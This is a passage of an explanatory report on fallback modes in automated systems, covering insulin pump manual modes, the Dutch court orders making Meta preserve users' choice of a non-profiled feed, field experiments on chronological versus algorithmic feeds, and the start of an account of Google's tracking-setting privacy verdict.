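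The trials measure averages, which can hide cases where manual mode is safer. An automated pump turns a wrong reading into a wrong dose before anyone checks the reading. If the sensor reads too low, the algorithm holds back insulin the person needs, and if it reads too high, the algorithm adds insulin that could cause severe low blood sugar. In manual mode, the pump keeps to its programmed rate whatever the sensor reads.

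In November 2025, Abbott recalled certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors that gave readings below the true level, and told customers to throw them away. By 7 January 2026, the company had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* describes an earlier recall of Libre 3 sensors that could read too high.

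But these figures are weak evidence for manual dosing. Libre 3 sensors can send readings to automated pumps, but many people use them without one, and the FDA's count does not separate the two groups. The FDA explains the danger in terms of human decisions. Someone who sees a falsely low number may eat too much carbohydrate, or skip or delay insulin. A person who switches to manual mode and still trusts the faulty sensor can make the same mistake as the algorithm. The programmed basal rate gives some protection because it continues despite the false reading, but mealtime and correction doses based on that reading can still be wrong. The FDA therefore tells patients to check with a blood glucose meter when a reading does not match their symptoms or expectations. This check protects them in either mode, but only if they notice the mismatch.

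The error is predictable for people who take hydroxyurea, a medicine that can make the sensor read too high. The simpler mode is clearly safer for them, and the Omnipod 5's instructions warn them not to use the algorithm at all, because it could deliver too much insulin and cause severely low blood sugar.

Manual mode can't fix a fault in the pump, which both modes use. In November 2026, the FDA announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi pumps that could falsely detect a blockage. The pump then stops delivering insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts it. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October, according to Newsroom America (2026). Turning off the dosing algorithm would not prevent the false alarms, so a person with a faulty pump needs a replacement or another way to take insulin, such as injections.

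Manual periods carry risks too. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, a review, describes a trial in which 26 adults on dialysis used a fully automated system for 20 days and conventional treatment for another 20. One person had severe low blood sugar during the automated period, while the algorithm was not running. A single case can't show that the gap in automation caused the event, but someone simply counting events in each period would have attributed it to the automated system.

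### What US rules require when automation stops

The FDA regulates the pump and the algorithm as separate devices, each with its own rule. *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) covers pumps that can take commands from an outside controller. It requires the maker to ensure that safe therapy continues when the connection to the controller fails, for example by having the pump return to a preprogrammed, safe delivery rate. The rule also defines these pumps as devices for use both alone and with a controller, so they need a basic function that works without the algorithm.

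The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) likewise requires the maker of the algorithm to keep therapy safe when communication is interrupted, lost or restored. Reconnecting can itself be risky, because if the pump has given a dose but its confirmation never reached the controller, the controller might order the same dose again. Makers must therefore test how the system handles commands, malfunctions and blockages during and after a break in the connection.

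Both devices must also record commands, alarms, malfunctions and lost connections. After an injury, investigators can use these records to work out whether the algorithm was in control, which the injury counts in a recall notice do not show. The controller's maker also needs a training plan for users and evidence from a human factors study that users can operate the device safely.

The controller rule does not explicitly require a manual switch. Its provisions on disengaging deal with lost connections, and another provision covers data outside specified limits. A sensor reading of 90 mg/dL when the true level is 200 could pass both checks, because the connection works and the number is plausible. The FDA tries to prevent such errors by generally allowing these controllers to take readings only from sensors it has cleared for the purpose. If a cleared sensor still gives a wrong reading, the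 wearer may have to notice and turn the automation off.

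## Facebook and Instagram: the feed without profiling

US rules require an insulin pump to keep delivering insulin safely when its automation stops, but they do not explicitly require a manual switch. EU law requires such a switch on the largest social networks. Meta's Facebook and Instagram use recommender systems to select and order posts. By default, these systems profile users based on what they click, search for, like, comment on and watch. Since March 2022, Meta has also offered a chronological feed without profiling, according to *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), Bits of Freedom's summary of its lawsuit. The Dutch digital rights group sued because users had trouble finding this feed and could not stay in it.

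### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on the duties of online platforms. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer an option without profiling for each of their recommender systems. A platform with a chronological home feed must therefore still offer such an option for its short videos. The option doesn't have to be chronological, so a platform could show everyone the same popular posts.

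Article 27(3) requires platforms to let users select and change their preferred option directly and easily, on the screen where the platform orders the content. It does not specify what should happen when someone closes the app and reopens it.

Article 25 bans designs that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. As DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025) explains, the law's preamble calls such designs "dark patterns" and includes those that impair choice "either on purpose or in effect". A court therefore doesn't have to find that a company meant to trick anyone.

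None of these articles requires platforms to make the feed without profiling the default, so a platform can comply fully while almost all of its users stay in the profiled feed.

### Meta's version before the ruling

Access to the simpler feed varied from screen to screen. The table is based on CADE's summary of the court's findings, *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*, and on the group's description of the apps.

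| Screen | How users could leave the profiled version | Did the judge accept the access? |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram home, iPhone and web | Switch from "For You" to "Following" on the screen | Yes |
| Instagram home, Android | Tap the Instagram logo, which gave no sign of other options | No |
| Instagram Reels (short videos) | Find a switch behind a label or by swiping | No |
| Facebook home | Open a separate menu | No |
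| Facebook Reels | No option, only a search page | No |
| Comments on both | Switch to "Latest" on the screen | Yes |

Users who found the chronological feed lost it when they closed the app, which reopened in the profiled feed. Reels also went back to profiling automatically. Users who chose the latest comments under one post had to choose them again under the next.

The simpler feed also lacked some functions. App users had to return to the profiled feed to reach their direct messages or activity overview, so they lost their choice of feed even if they only wanted to answer a friend. According to Bits of Freedom, the chronological feed also had a prominent arrow leading back to the profiled one.

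Resetting the feed lets a company discourage a choice it has to offer. The chronological option works, but users have to keep selecting it to avoid returning to the profiled feed. Suppose a person opens Instagram ten times a day and checks messages during five of those visits. They would have to select the chronological feed 15 times a day, or about 5,500 times a year, to keep reading it.

Bits of Freedom (2025) attributes the design to Meta's business model, because the profiled feed lets the company show more advertisements based on interests and behaviour. This gives Meta a motive but doesn't prove that Meta built the reset for that purpose. Instagram's iPhone app and website already had a fairly direct switch, so Meta had not hidden the option everywhere.

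### The ruling of 2 October 2025

Bits of Freedom and other European organisations first complained to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish authority that shares supervision of Meta with the European Commission, in April 2025 (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). Then the Dutch government fell, and the country faced an election on 29 October. Rejo Zenger, who leads policy work at Bits of Freedom, told Jahangir that the group could no longer wait for a decision from the Commission, which had received part of the complaint (Jahangir, 2025, *What a Dutch Court Ruling Against Meta Signals for Private DSA Enforcement*).

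The group went to the Amsterdam District Court for summary proceedings, in which a judge can quickly issue a provisional order. The hearing was on 22 September, and the judge ruled on 2 October.

The ruling depended on the meaning of "preferred option". The judge considered choosing the feed without profiling a deliberate decision, because a user has to do something to get it, and moving to another part of the app is not a deliberate decision to undo that choice. He concluded that a platform that makes people choose again each time they open it does not comply with Article 27(3). He also found it plausible that the repetition causes "choice fatigue" and seriously interferes with users' autonomy, which made the reset a dark pattern under Article 25. Plausibility was enough at this stage, so the ruling does not establish how many people gave up.

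The judge gave Meta two weeks to preserve a user's choice when they moved around the platform or reopened it, and to make the option directly and easily accessible on the screens where it was not. Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day it did not fully comply, up to €5 million. The order covered only users in the Netherlands.

Of the three conditions for a real fallback, the order dealt mainly with persistence. Where the option was missing, as on Facebook Reels, users also could not stop the profiling at all. The order dealt much less with the remaining condition, that the basic function continues.

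### Meta's arguments and the courts' answers

A Meta spokesperson told AFP that the company fundamentally disagreed with the ruling and had already made substantial changes to its systems to meet its obligations, according to a report carried by SpaceDaily. Much of the dispute in court was about timing.

Meta had told the district court that the changes would be radical and take at least six to twelve months. After losing, it asked for a suspension until 31 January 2026. According to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2025:2886* (2025), Meta argued that the work affected the core of both platforms and had to pass privacy, security and testing procedures, and that Apple and Google had to approve the new apps. Bits of Freedom had argued that Meta only needed to change its interface and settings, and that X, Bluesky, LinkedIn and Strava showed how easily a platform could remember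 such a choice.

On 28 October, the day before the election, the appeal judges suspended the order until 31 December. They accepted that a temporary fix might be quicker, but thought it would save little time and carry much greater risks. Dutch users therefore went into the election without the protection that had been sought so urgently.

Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, just over three months after the ruling. Its original estimate of at least six months was clearly too long for most users, but two weeks was also too short. The appeal judges wrote that the suspension had implicitly acknowledged that the original deadline was unrealistic, and they saw no need to rule on it again. Bits of Freedom (2026) incorrectly says they upheld it.

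Meta also argued that the case would stop being urgent after the election, so any order should end then. The judges disagreed because the group was trying to stop a continuing violation and protect people's freedom to gather information, which also matters outside elections. Meta's other measures against election risks did not replace its duties under the DSA.

Meta asked for an order that would expire in October, but also said that the work would take at least six months. Fabbri, in *Ineffective by design*, sees a contradiction here and concludes that Meta did not intend to comply at all. That seems too strong, since lawyers often make alternative arguments and Meta did make most of the changes by early January. But if the judge had accepted both arguments, the order would have expired before Meta had to change anything.

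Meta said publicly that the issue belonged with the Commission and European regulators rather than national courts, and that the Dutch ruling threatened the EU's single digital market. Its concern has a practical basis, because courts in 27 countries could interpret the same article differently, and Meta might have to build different apps for each. The ruling has already given users in the Netherlands a choice that people elsewhere in the EU may not have.

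However, the DSA allows both routes. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Kathmann (GroenLinks-PvdA) aan de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2025), a set of parliamentary questions, two members of the Dutch government answered that supervision by regulators does not rule out civil lawsuits, citing the article that allows collective actions. They also said the court had not created a stricter Dutch standard, because it had interpreted a law that applies throughout the EU. The EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides how that law is interpreted.

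Waiting for the Commission would also have left users without an answer for longer. Fabbri notes that the Commission has not issued an official interpretation of Article 27(3) with design suggestions. But private enforcement requires someone who can pay for it. Zenger said the group had to raise substantial funds quickly and risked paying Meta's lawyers if it lost. The district court awarded the group only €2,143.47 in costs.

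### The appeal judgment of 10 March 2026

One working day before the appeal hearing in January, Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA, so the appeal judges left the finding in place without testing it themselves. Meta still disagreed, but said it would argue the point in full proceedings, where a court can examine the case in more depth. *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (Sterling, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the company was confident it complied.

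The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the two orders and dealt mainly with urgency and penalties. Meta had said that about 4% of users would not see the changes until mid-March, because it was still finding bugs and other technical problems. The judges called this a small percentage but a significant number of people. The lawsuit put the number of Dutch users at 9.9 million on Facebook and 8.2 million on Instagram, so 4% would be roughly 400,000 and 330,000 people, with some overlap.

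The judges doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the old maximum after 50 days, and further delay would have cost it nothing more under the order. The new maximum covers 100 days. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million, which would have covered 1,000 days, but the judges saw insufficient reason to set the maximum that high.

The penalty could start accruing on 1 January. If Meta was in breach for as long as the remaining 4% had the old interface, the penalty for the 74 days to 15 March would be €7.4 million, more than the original maximum. This figure is an illustration, because Bits of Freedom and Meta have continued to discuss whether the company made all the changes on time.

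### What Bits of Freedom did not win

The group also objected to the small downward arrow beside "For You" on Instagram, arguing that too few people would realise it led to another feed. The appeal judges disagreed, considering the arrow a common symbol for a menu and finding it sufficiently plausible that users would understand it. Meta can therefore meet the "directly and easily accessible" requirement without showing both feeds side by side with equal prominence. A user who never wonders what the arrow does can still miss the choice, so this part of the ruling may limit uptake.

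A bigger gap is that neither court decided whether Meta may remove functions from the feed without profiling. The district judge found that Bits of Freedom had not attached a specific demand to its complaint about the missing functions, and the group did not properly correct this on appeal. This matters because a platform could remember a user's choice and still make the chosen feed so inconvenient that few people keep it.

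The district judge had also refused to make Meta label its screens as "Profiled", show pop-ups or disclose more about how its recommender systems work. He dismissed the claims against Meta's American parent company and its Dutch sales subsidiary because Meta Ireland provides both platforms in Europe.

### Compliance and the Supreme Court case

Bits of Freedom spent months checking the apps. In its *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), published on 26 August, Zenger writes that Meta now seems to comply with all of the court's orders. This is fairly strong evidence because it comes from Meta's opponent in the case, though the wording is tentative. Meta had introduced the changes in stages and often showed different groups different versions of the same screen, so when testers saw the old design, it was hard to tell whether they had found a bug, an experiment or a failure to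 follow the order.

Meta has taken the case to the Hoge Raad, the Dutch Supreme Court, as Bits of Freedom announced on 21 May. The case was still pending in late August. The Supreme Court checks whether the lower courts applied the law correctly and does not reassess the facts. Fabbri expects a ruling for Bits of Freedom could influence how courts elsewhere in the EU read Articles 27 and 38, while a ruling for Meta could let it bring back the old feed in the Netherlands. Separately, Meta could challenge the finding against it in the full proceedings it has announced.

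The case shows that a court can make a user's choice of feed persist. Even if the victory lasts, it offers little evidence of how many people use the simpler feed or how chronological feeds affect people. In August 2025, the Commission invited bids for research into how users interact with recommender systems, including how often they switch to an option without profiling.

### Making the simpler feed the default for minors

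New York and California have passed laws that make the simpler feed the default for minors. New York's SAFE for Kids Act of 2024 bars covered platforms from giving anyone under 18 an "addictive feed" unless a parent consents. The term broadly means a feed that selects or ranks posts using information about the user or their device. Platforms can still show posts from accounts the minor has chosen to follow. California's SB 976, also from 2024, has a similar rule.

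Under these laws, young people stay in the simpler mode by default and a parent has to act to turn on the profiled feed, whereas Meta's reset required users to act to stay in the simpler mode. New York's law also forbids platforms to withhold or degrade features because they cannot show a minor an addictive feed, which addresses the kind of complaint that the Dutch courts left undecided. But a default for minors works only if the platform knows who is a minor. Until the end of 2026, California's law as enacted covers users whom a platform actually knows to be minors. From 1 January 2027, the platform must reasonably determine that a user is an adult before showing them an addictive feed without parental consent.

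Both laws have moved slowly. New York's restrictions take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general, who published proposed rules in September 2025, issues final ones. In California, the trade association NetChoice, whose members include Meta, sued on free-speech grounds. In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block the feed restrictions as a whole but blocked a requirement to hide "like" counts by default. It considered the challenge to the age checks premature and left individual platforms free to bring their own cases.

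### The Commission's findings on addictive design

On 10 July 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram breaches the DSA, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). It accused Meta of failing to assess properly how these features affect users' physical and mental wellbeing, and of disregarding information about how long minors use the apps at night.

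The Commission also considers Meta's existing controls too weak. Users can easily dismiss the tools for limiting their time, including those on by default for teenagers. Parental controls work only for parents with the technical knowledge and time to understand them. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective screen-time breaks and make its recommender system less focused on engagement.

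The Dutch order, by contrast, made it easier to leave the profiled feed but did not change the feed itself. In the harm formula, a safer full mode protects people who never look for a fallback, although it reduces the benefit of switching.

The findings are not yet binding. Meta can examine the evidence and respond, and only a final decision could lead to a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), Julian Morgan argues that the legal basis is weak, even though the harm is real. The Commission relies on Articles 34 and 35, which require very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks". These articles mention changes to design and recommender systems, but not autoplay or infinite scroll. Morgan thinks Meta could persuade a court that it could not have foreseen such specific demands. He also thinks the Commission should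 have published guidelines first.

A final decision may also take a long time. The Commission took about 17 months to go from preliminary findings to a decision against X, and at that pace it would decide on Meta's addictive design in December 2027. The Dutch judge had a much narrower question to decide, because Article 38 requires a feed without profiling and Article 27(3) requires easy access to the choice. Broad duties to reduce risk can cover more of a platform's design, but they leave a company more room to dispute what it has to change.

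## Experiments on switching off the feed algorithm

The Dutch courts ruled that Meta must let people stay in the feed without profiling, but did not have to decide whether that feed is better for anyone. Researchers have tested whether it is by randomly assigning people to an algorithmic or a chronological feed. Most of these experiments are about politics, and they usually measure opinions, time spent on the platform, and affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

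### The 2020 experiment with Meta

Andrew Guess of Princeton University and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment with Meta during the 2020 US election and published the results in *Science* in 2023. Meta recruited the participants in August 2020 through survey invitations at the top of their Facebook and Instagram feeds, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*. On Facebook, the experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December. A randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while a control group kept the usual algorithmic feed.

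The researchers predicted that the chronological feed would reduce polarisation, but also that people would know less about the campaign and take less part in politics. The Star's *Social media use falls if algorithm based feeds removed, study finds* (2023) reported that people spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes, knowledge and offline behaviour did not detectably change.

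Switching off the algorithm changed what people saw a great deal. UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023), a release from one of the universities involved, lists the differences on Facebook. The chronological feed had less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. It also had more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. The algorithm had apparently been holding back some untrustworthy posts, and switching it off removed that protection.

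### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

Under the research agreement, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons and could not censor the findings, according to UT Austin. But Meta controlled the algorithm that the control group used and changed it during the experiment.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election, which Guess and colleagues had not reported. Meta made these changes so that news from untrustworthy sources would be less visible while false claims of voter fraud were spreading. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share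 of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their article that a different ranking system might have produced different results. The caveat was fair but general, and readers could not have learned from it that the system had changed partway through the experiment.

If the changes caused the entire 24% fall and applied throughout the experiment, a rough estimate is that without them the algorithmic feed would have had 0.591 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78 times as much untrustworthy content as the chronological feed, a gap of 22% instead of 40.9%. The true correction may be smaller, because the fall began only on 3 November, with about 50 of the experiment's 90 days left, or larger, because a surge in election misinformation may have hidden part of the changes' effect. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content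 differently. Facebook's usual algorithm probably still showed less of it than the chronological feed did, but by a smaller margin than the article suggests.

The dispute also affects the finding on attitudes, because for much of the experiment the researchers compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's algorithm. Someone switching from the everyday version might benefit more. Outsiders can't check this because the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are not public.

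### Switching in both directions on X

The Meta experiment tested only what happens when people stop using the algorithm. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when people start using it. The researchers did not need X's cooperation, because in 2023 any user could choose between an algorithmic tab, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". "Following" showed only posts from accounts the user followed, while "For you" reordered those posts and added posts from other accounts.

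The polling company YouGov recruited US adults who used X at least several times a month, and 4,965 of them completed the study. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic feed, the default, and 24% the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, so some people in each starting group switched feeds and others kept theirs.

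In the final survey, 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Some also installed a browser extension that recorded their feed setting, and 89% of these were on the assigned feed.

The table compares people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. The figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. On the political measures, a positive number means a more conservative position.

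| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Seeing the investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All policy and news questions combined | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
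| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations is small, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. Still, it took only seven weeks, and X has tens of millions of American users. The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. A shortage of participants does not explain this, because the comparison for switching off included 3,759 people, about three times the 1,206 in the comparison for switching on.

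Whether people see a move towards conservative positions as harmful depends on their politics. But people of any politics might object to a ranking system changing their opinions without their noticing, and a fallback control is meant to let them avoid that.

### Why opinions did not move back

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain the result. The browser extension saved the first 100 posts each participant would see in each feed. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one. Political activists wrote 22% of the posts in the chronological feed and 27% in the algorithmic one. Conservative posts were also more common in the algorithmic feed, both for Democrats and for everyone else.

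People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed began to follow some of the accounts it showed them. At the end of the study, 11.7% of them followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. When people switched off the algorithmic feed, the types of accounts they followed did not change significantly.

A chronological feed shows whatever the followed accounts post, so it still reflects these earlier choices. The researchers checked this by comparing the chronological feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks on different settings. The feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. This is the most direct evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from only the few hundred people who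 ran the extension at the end.

The answers about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, fit the same explanation. About 33% of people who stayed on the chronological feed had a negative attitude to him, compared with 41% of those who switched to the algorithm and 41% of those who had been on it all along. Among people who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed, the figure was still 40% after seven weeks.

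Experiments in which people quit a platform altogether offer some indirect support. Gauthier and colleagues note that leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Quitting, however, also removes posts from followed accounts, which people keep when they only change feeds.

The two starting groups may also be different kinds of people. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more often college graduates and more interested in news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but they could not rule out unmeasured differences. For example, a stronger wish for control might lead someone both to choose the chronological feed and to react differently to an algorithm.

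### Late switches and early defaults

If the explanation is right, even a real fallback can come too late to undo the influence, because the user keeps reading accounts that the algorithm introduced. In the harm formula, the simpler mode then does almost as much of this harm as the full mode, so even very high uptake would prevent little of it.

Turning the algorithm off by default from a person's first day on a platform should have a larger effect than switching it off later, because they would choose which accounts to follow before the algorithm could influence them. The New York and California laws on minors come closer to such a default than the Dutch ruling does. But they let platforms keep showing posts from accounts a minor already follows, so a teenager who joined years ago would still see posts from accounts the old feed led them to follow.

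The evidence for an early default is indirect. The X experiment shows what happened when established users turned the algorithm on, and many of them may have used it before. In *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026), Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist at the Complutense University of Madrid, said the study has no information about newcomers to the platform. New users with a chronological feed also have to find accounts to follow, and if the platform recommends accounts, its algorithm still shapes whom they follow.

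A platform could make switching off the algorithm more useful to existing users by showing them which accounts they had found through recommendations and offering to remove them. A registered Instagram trial, *Curating your Feed*, will test something similar. Researchers from the Paris School of Economics, Bocconi University and the University of St. Gallen plan to teach users aged 18 to 35 to curate their own feeds, then measure the effects on what they see, their wellbeing and their political attitudes. The trial is due to run until the end of 2027.

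### How far the X results apply

The experiment covered active X users in one country over seven weeks, about a year before Elon Musk, X's owner, endorsed Trump. Effects could grow or fade over several years, and people who rarely open X would probably change less. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the algorithm promotes whatever is engaging, which in this setting happened to be conservative content. In another country, the same kind of ranking could push opinion in a different direction.

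The researchers paid participants $2.50 for keeping to their assigned feed and returning for the final survey, and reminded them twice to stay on it. The high compliance is therefore weak evidence of how many people would stick with a chronological feed on their own. The share of participants who already used one before the study, 24%, is a better guide. That share is high for a setting that was not the default, perhaps because X displayed both tabs on the home screen. It would probably be lower among all users, since the study admitted only active ones.

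X has also changed the simpler mode since then. According to Social Media Today, Grok, the company's AI system, now ranks the posts in the "Following" tab by default, and the app opens on "For you" even if the user last closed it on "Following". In the Dutch case, Bits of Freedom had named X as a platform that remembered its users' choice. NDTV's *Elon Musk Launches 'Following' Feed On X* quotes Musk as saying that a chronological version is still available, but users have to select it. The 2023 results therefore no longer describe what the tab shows by default.

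### Time spent and wellbeing

Many people want to leave an algorithmic feed because they feel they scroll too much or feel worse afterwards. Participants in the X experiment answered questions about life satisfaction and happiness, and switching the algorithm on or off did not significantly affect their answers. For people who turned it off, the estimated change was 0.01 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.04. A large benefit over seven weeks is therefore unlikely, at least on X.

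Experiments on short-video apps show clearer changes in how people use them. Masciantonio and Gugushvili (2025), in *What TikTok Personalization Reveals About Human-AI Interaction*, ran a two-week field experiment with 612 people in the EU, where the law gives TikTok users the right to turn personalisation off. Turning it off significantly reduced problematic use of the app but had no measurable effect on mental health or affective polarisation.

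*For you vs. for everyone* (2025) followed 88 TikTok users for one week on their normal feed and one on a less personalised feed. In the second week, they opened the app less often, spent less time on it and had more control over their use, but they also enjoyed it less. The study had no control group, so some of the change could have happened because people were taking part in a study and reporting on their habits every day. The loss of enjoyment is a drawback of the simpler mode, and it may be why people spent less time on the app.

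Temporarily turning off personalisation may have a more lasting effect on people's habits than temporarily quitting an app. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) describes an experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, in which researchers paid people either to turn off personalisation or to stop using the app for four weeks. Afterwards, the people who had turned off personalisation used Douyin significantly less than the control group and reported working or studying more efficiently. Those who had stopped using the app returned to their usual habits and, to the researchers' surprise, had poorer mental health.

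This differs from the result on X, where seven weeks without the algorithm did not change opinions. Time spent depends partly on how appealing the feed is each day, while political views may depend more on the accounts a person has followed for years. Switching the algorithm off late could therefore help someone who wants to scroll less, even if it does little to change their views.

### Changing the algorithm instead of removing it

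William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues looked for a ranking that works better than both the usual algorithm and no algorithm. They recruited 2,000 users of Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 US election, each participant had one of three feeds. The first promoted posts likely to attract reactions, as the large platforms do. The second reduced the weight of the few accounts that such ranking usually amplifies, and the third was chronological.

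After the election, people with the engagement-based feed saw 57.3% more political posts than people with the chronological feed, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). People with the engagement-based feed also overestimated how much others in their network disliked the opposing party. People enjoyed Bluesky more with the rebalanced feed than with the engagement-based one. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that people also had a positive experience with the chronological feed.

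The Bluesky result is the reverse of Facebook's, where the chronological feed had more political content than the algorithmic one. On X, the chronological feed had slightly less, at 47% of posts compared with 50%. Whether a simpler feed is calmer or less political depends on what the algorithm it replaces promoted and held back, so a result from one platform doesn't reliably predict the result on another.

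Reranking has also changed how people feel about the other party, which switching to a chronological feed did not do on Meta's platforms or X. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. They then changed how prominently these posts appeared to 1,256 people for ten days. This shifted participants' feelings by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale of warmth towards each party.

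*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings for six months on Facebook, Reddit and X. Among the 9,386 participants, the gap in warmth between the parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees on average. The gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over the past few decades, so the reduction equals roughly two and a half years of growth. Wellbeing did not change, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The researchers could alter only what people saw on desktop computers, which may have weakened the effect.

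Stray and colleagues did not include a chronological feed, so their experiment can't show whether improving the ranking is better than switching it off. The results suggest that a platform could reduce some harm by improving the ranking in its full mode. But it would have to keep the improved ranking, and Bagchi and colleagues note that Meta withdrew its emergency changes after the election. A user can choose the chronological feed without waiting for the company to improve the algorithm.

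### What might happen if everyone switched

All these experiments changed the feeds of only a small group of users. Politicians and activists had no reason to post differently, because almost all of their audience still used the algorithm. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises this as a limitation of the Meta experiment, since ranking may also affect attitudes by rewarding people for writing certain kinds of posts. If a chronological feed became the default for everyone, divisive posts might lose some of that reward, an effect that no experiment on individual users can measure.

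Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, used a simulation to estimate some of the wider effects. They modelled how Italian Twitter users retweeted politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022, separating what the platform showed people from how they reacted. When they replaced the platform's ranking with chronological order for everyone, users spread their attention across more accounts, and the audiences of different groups of accounts overlapped more in every month simulated. Engagement fell modestly.

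The model reproduced the real month-to-month changes in audience overlap only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.61. It also takes the posts of politicians and news outlets as given, so it can't show whether they would write differently for a chronological audience. Users in the model retweet only accounts they retweeted the month before, which leaves out the discovery of new accounts. Gauthier and colleagues consider such discovery the main reason that the algorithm's influence lasts.

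## Google: data collected after users switched tracking off

Unlike switching off a feed algorithm, which changes the posts on the screen, turning off Google's Web & App Activity setting had effects that users could not fully see. It stopped Google from saving their activity to their accounts, but Google kept collecting data about what they did in other companies' apps. In September 2025, a federal jury in San Francisco found that this had invaded the privacy of about 98 million people and awarded them $425.7 million.

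### What the setting promised

Judge Richard Seeborg described Google's Web & App Activity setting in *Order Denying Google's Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Google told users that the setting saved their activity on its sites and apps to give them faster searches, better recommendations and more personalised experiences. A supplemental setting extended this to Chrome history and to activity on "sites, apps, and devices that use Google services". It worked only while the main setting was on.

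Many apps from other companies use Google services. Google offers developers ready-made code, including a kit called Firebase. Its free analytics tool shows developers how people use their apps and respond to advertisements. An expert for the plaintiffs reported that 60% of the top apps included the tool. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a page on the lawsuit's official website, lists Uber, Venmo, TikTok and WhatsApp among the apps containing Google's code.

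### A taxi booking with the setting on and off

Suppose someone taps an ad for a taxi app, installs the app and books a ride. Google's code reports these events and an identifier for the phone to Google, whatever tracking setting the user has chosen in their Google account. Google then runs a "consent check" to look up that setting and stores the record in one of two places depending on the result.

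| Step | Setting on | Setting off |
|---|---|---|
| The app sends Google a record of the event | Yes | Yes |
| Google stores the record under | The user's Google account | An identifier for the device |
| Google adds the event to the user's saved activity | Yes | No |
| Google can use the event to personalise its services | Yes | No, according to Google |
| The taxi company gets statistics on how people use its app | Yes | Yes |
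| Google can connect the advertisement to the later booking | Yes | Yes |

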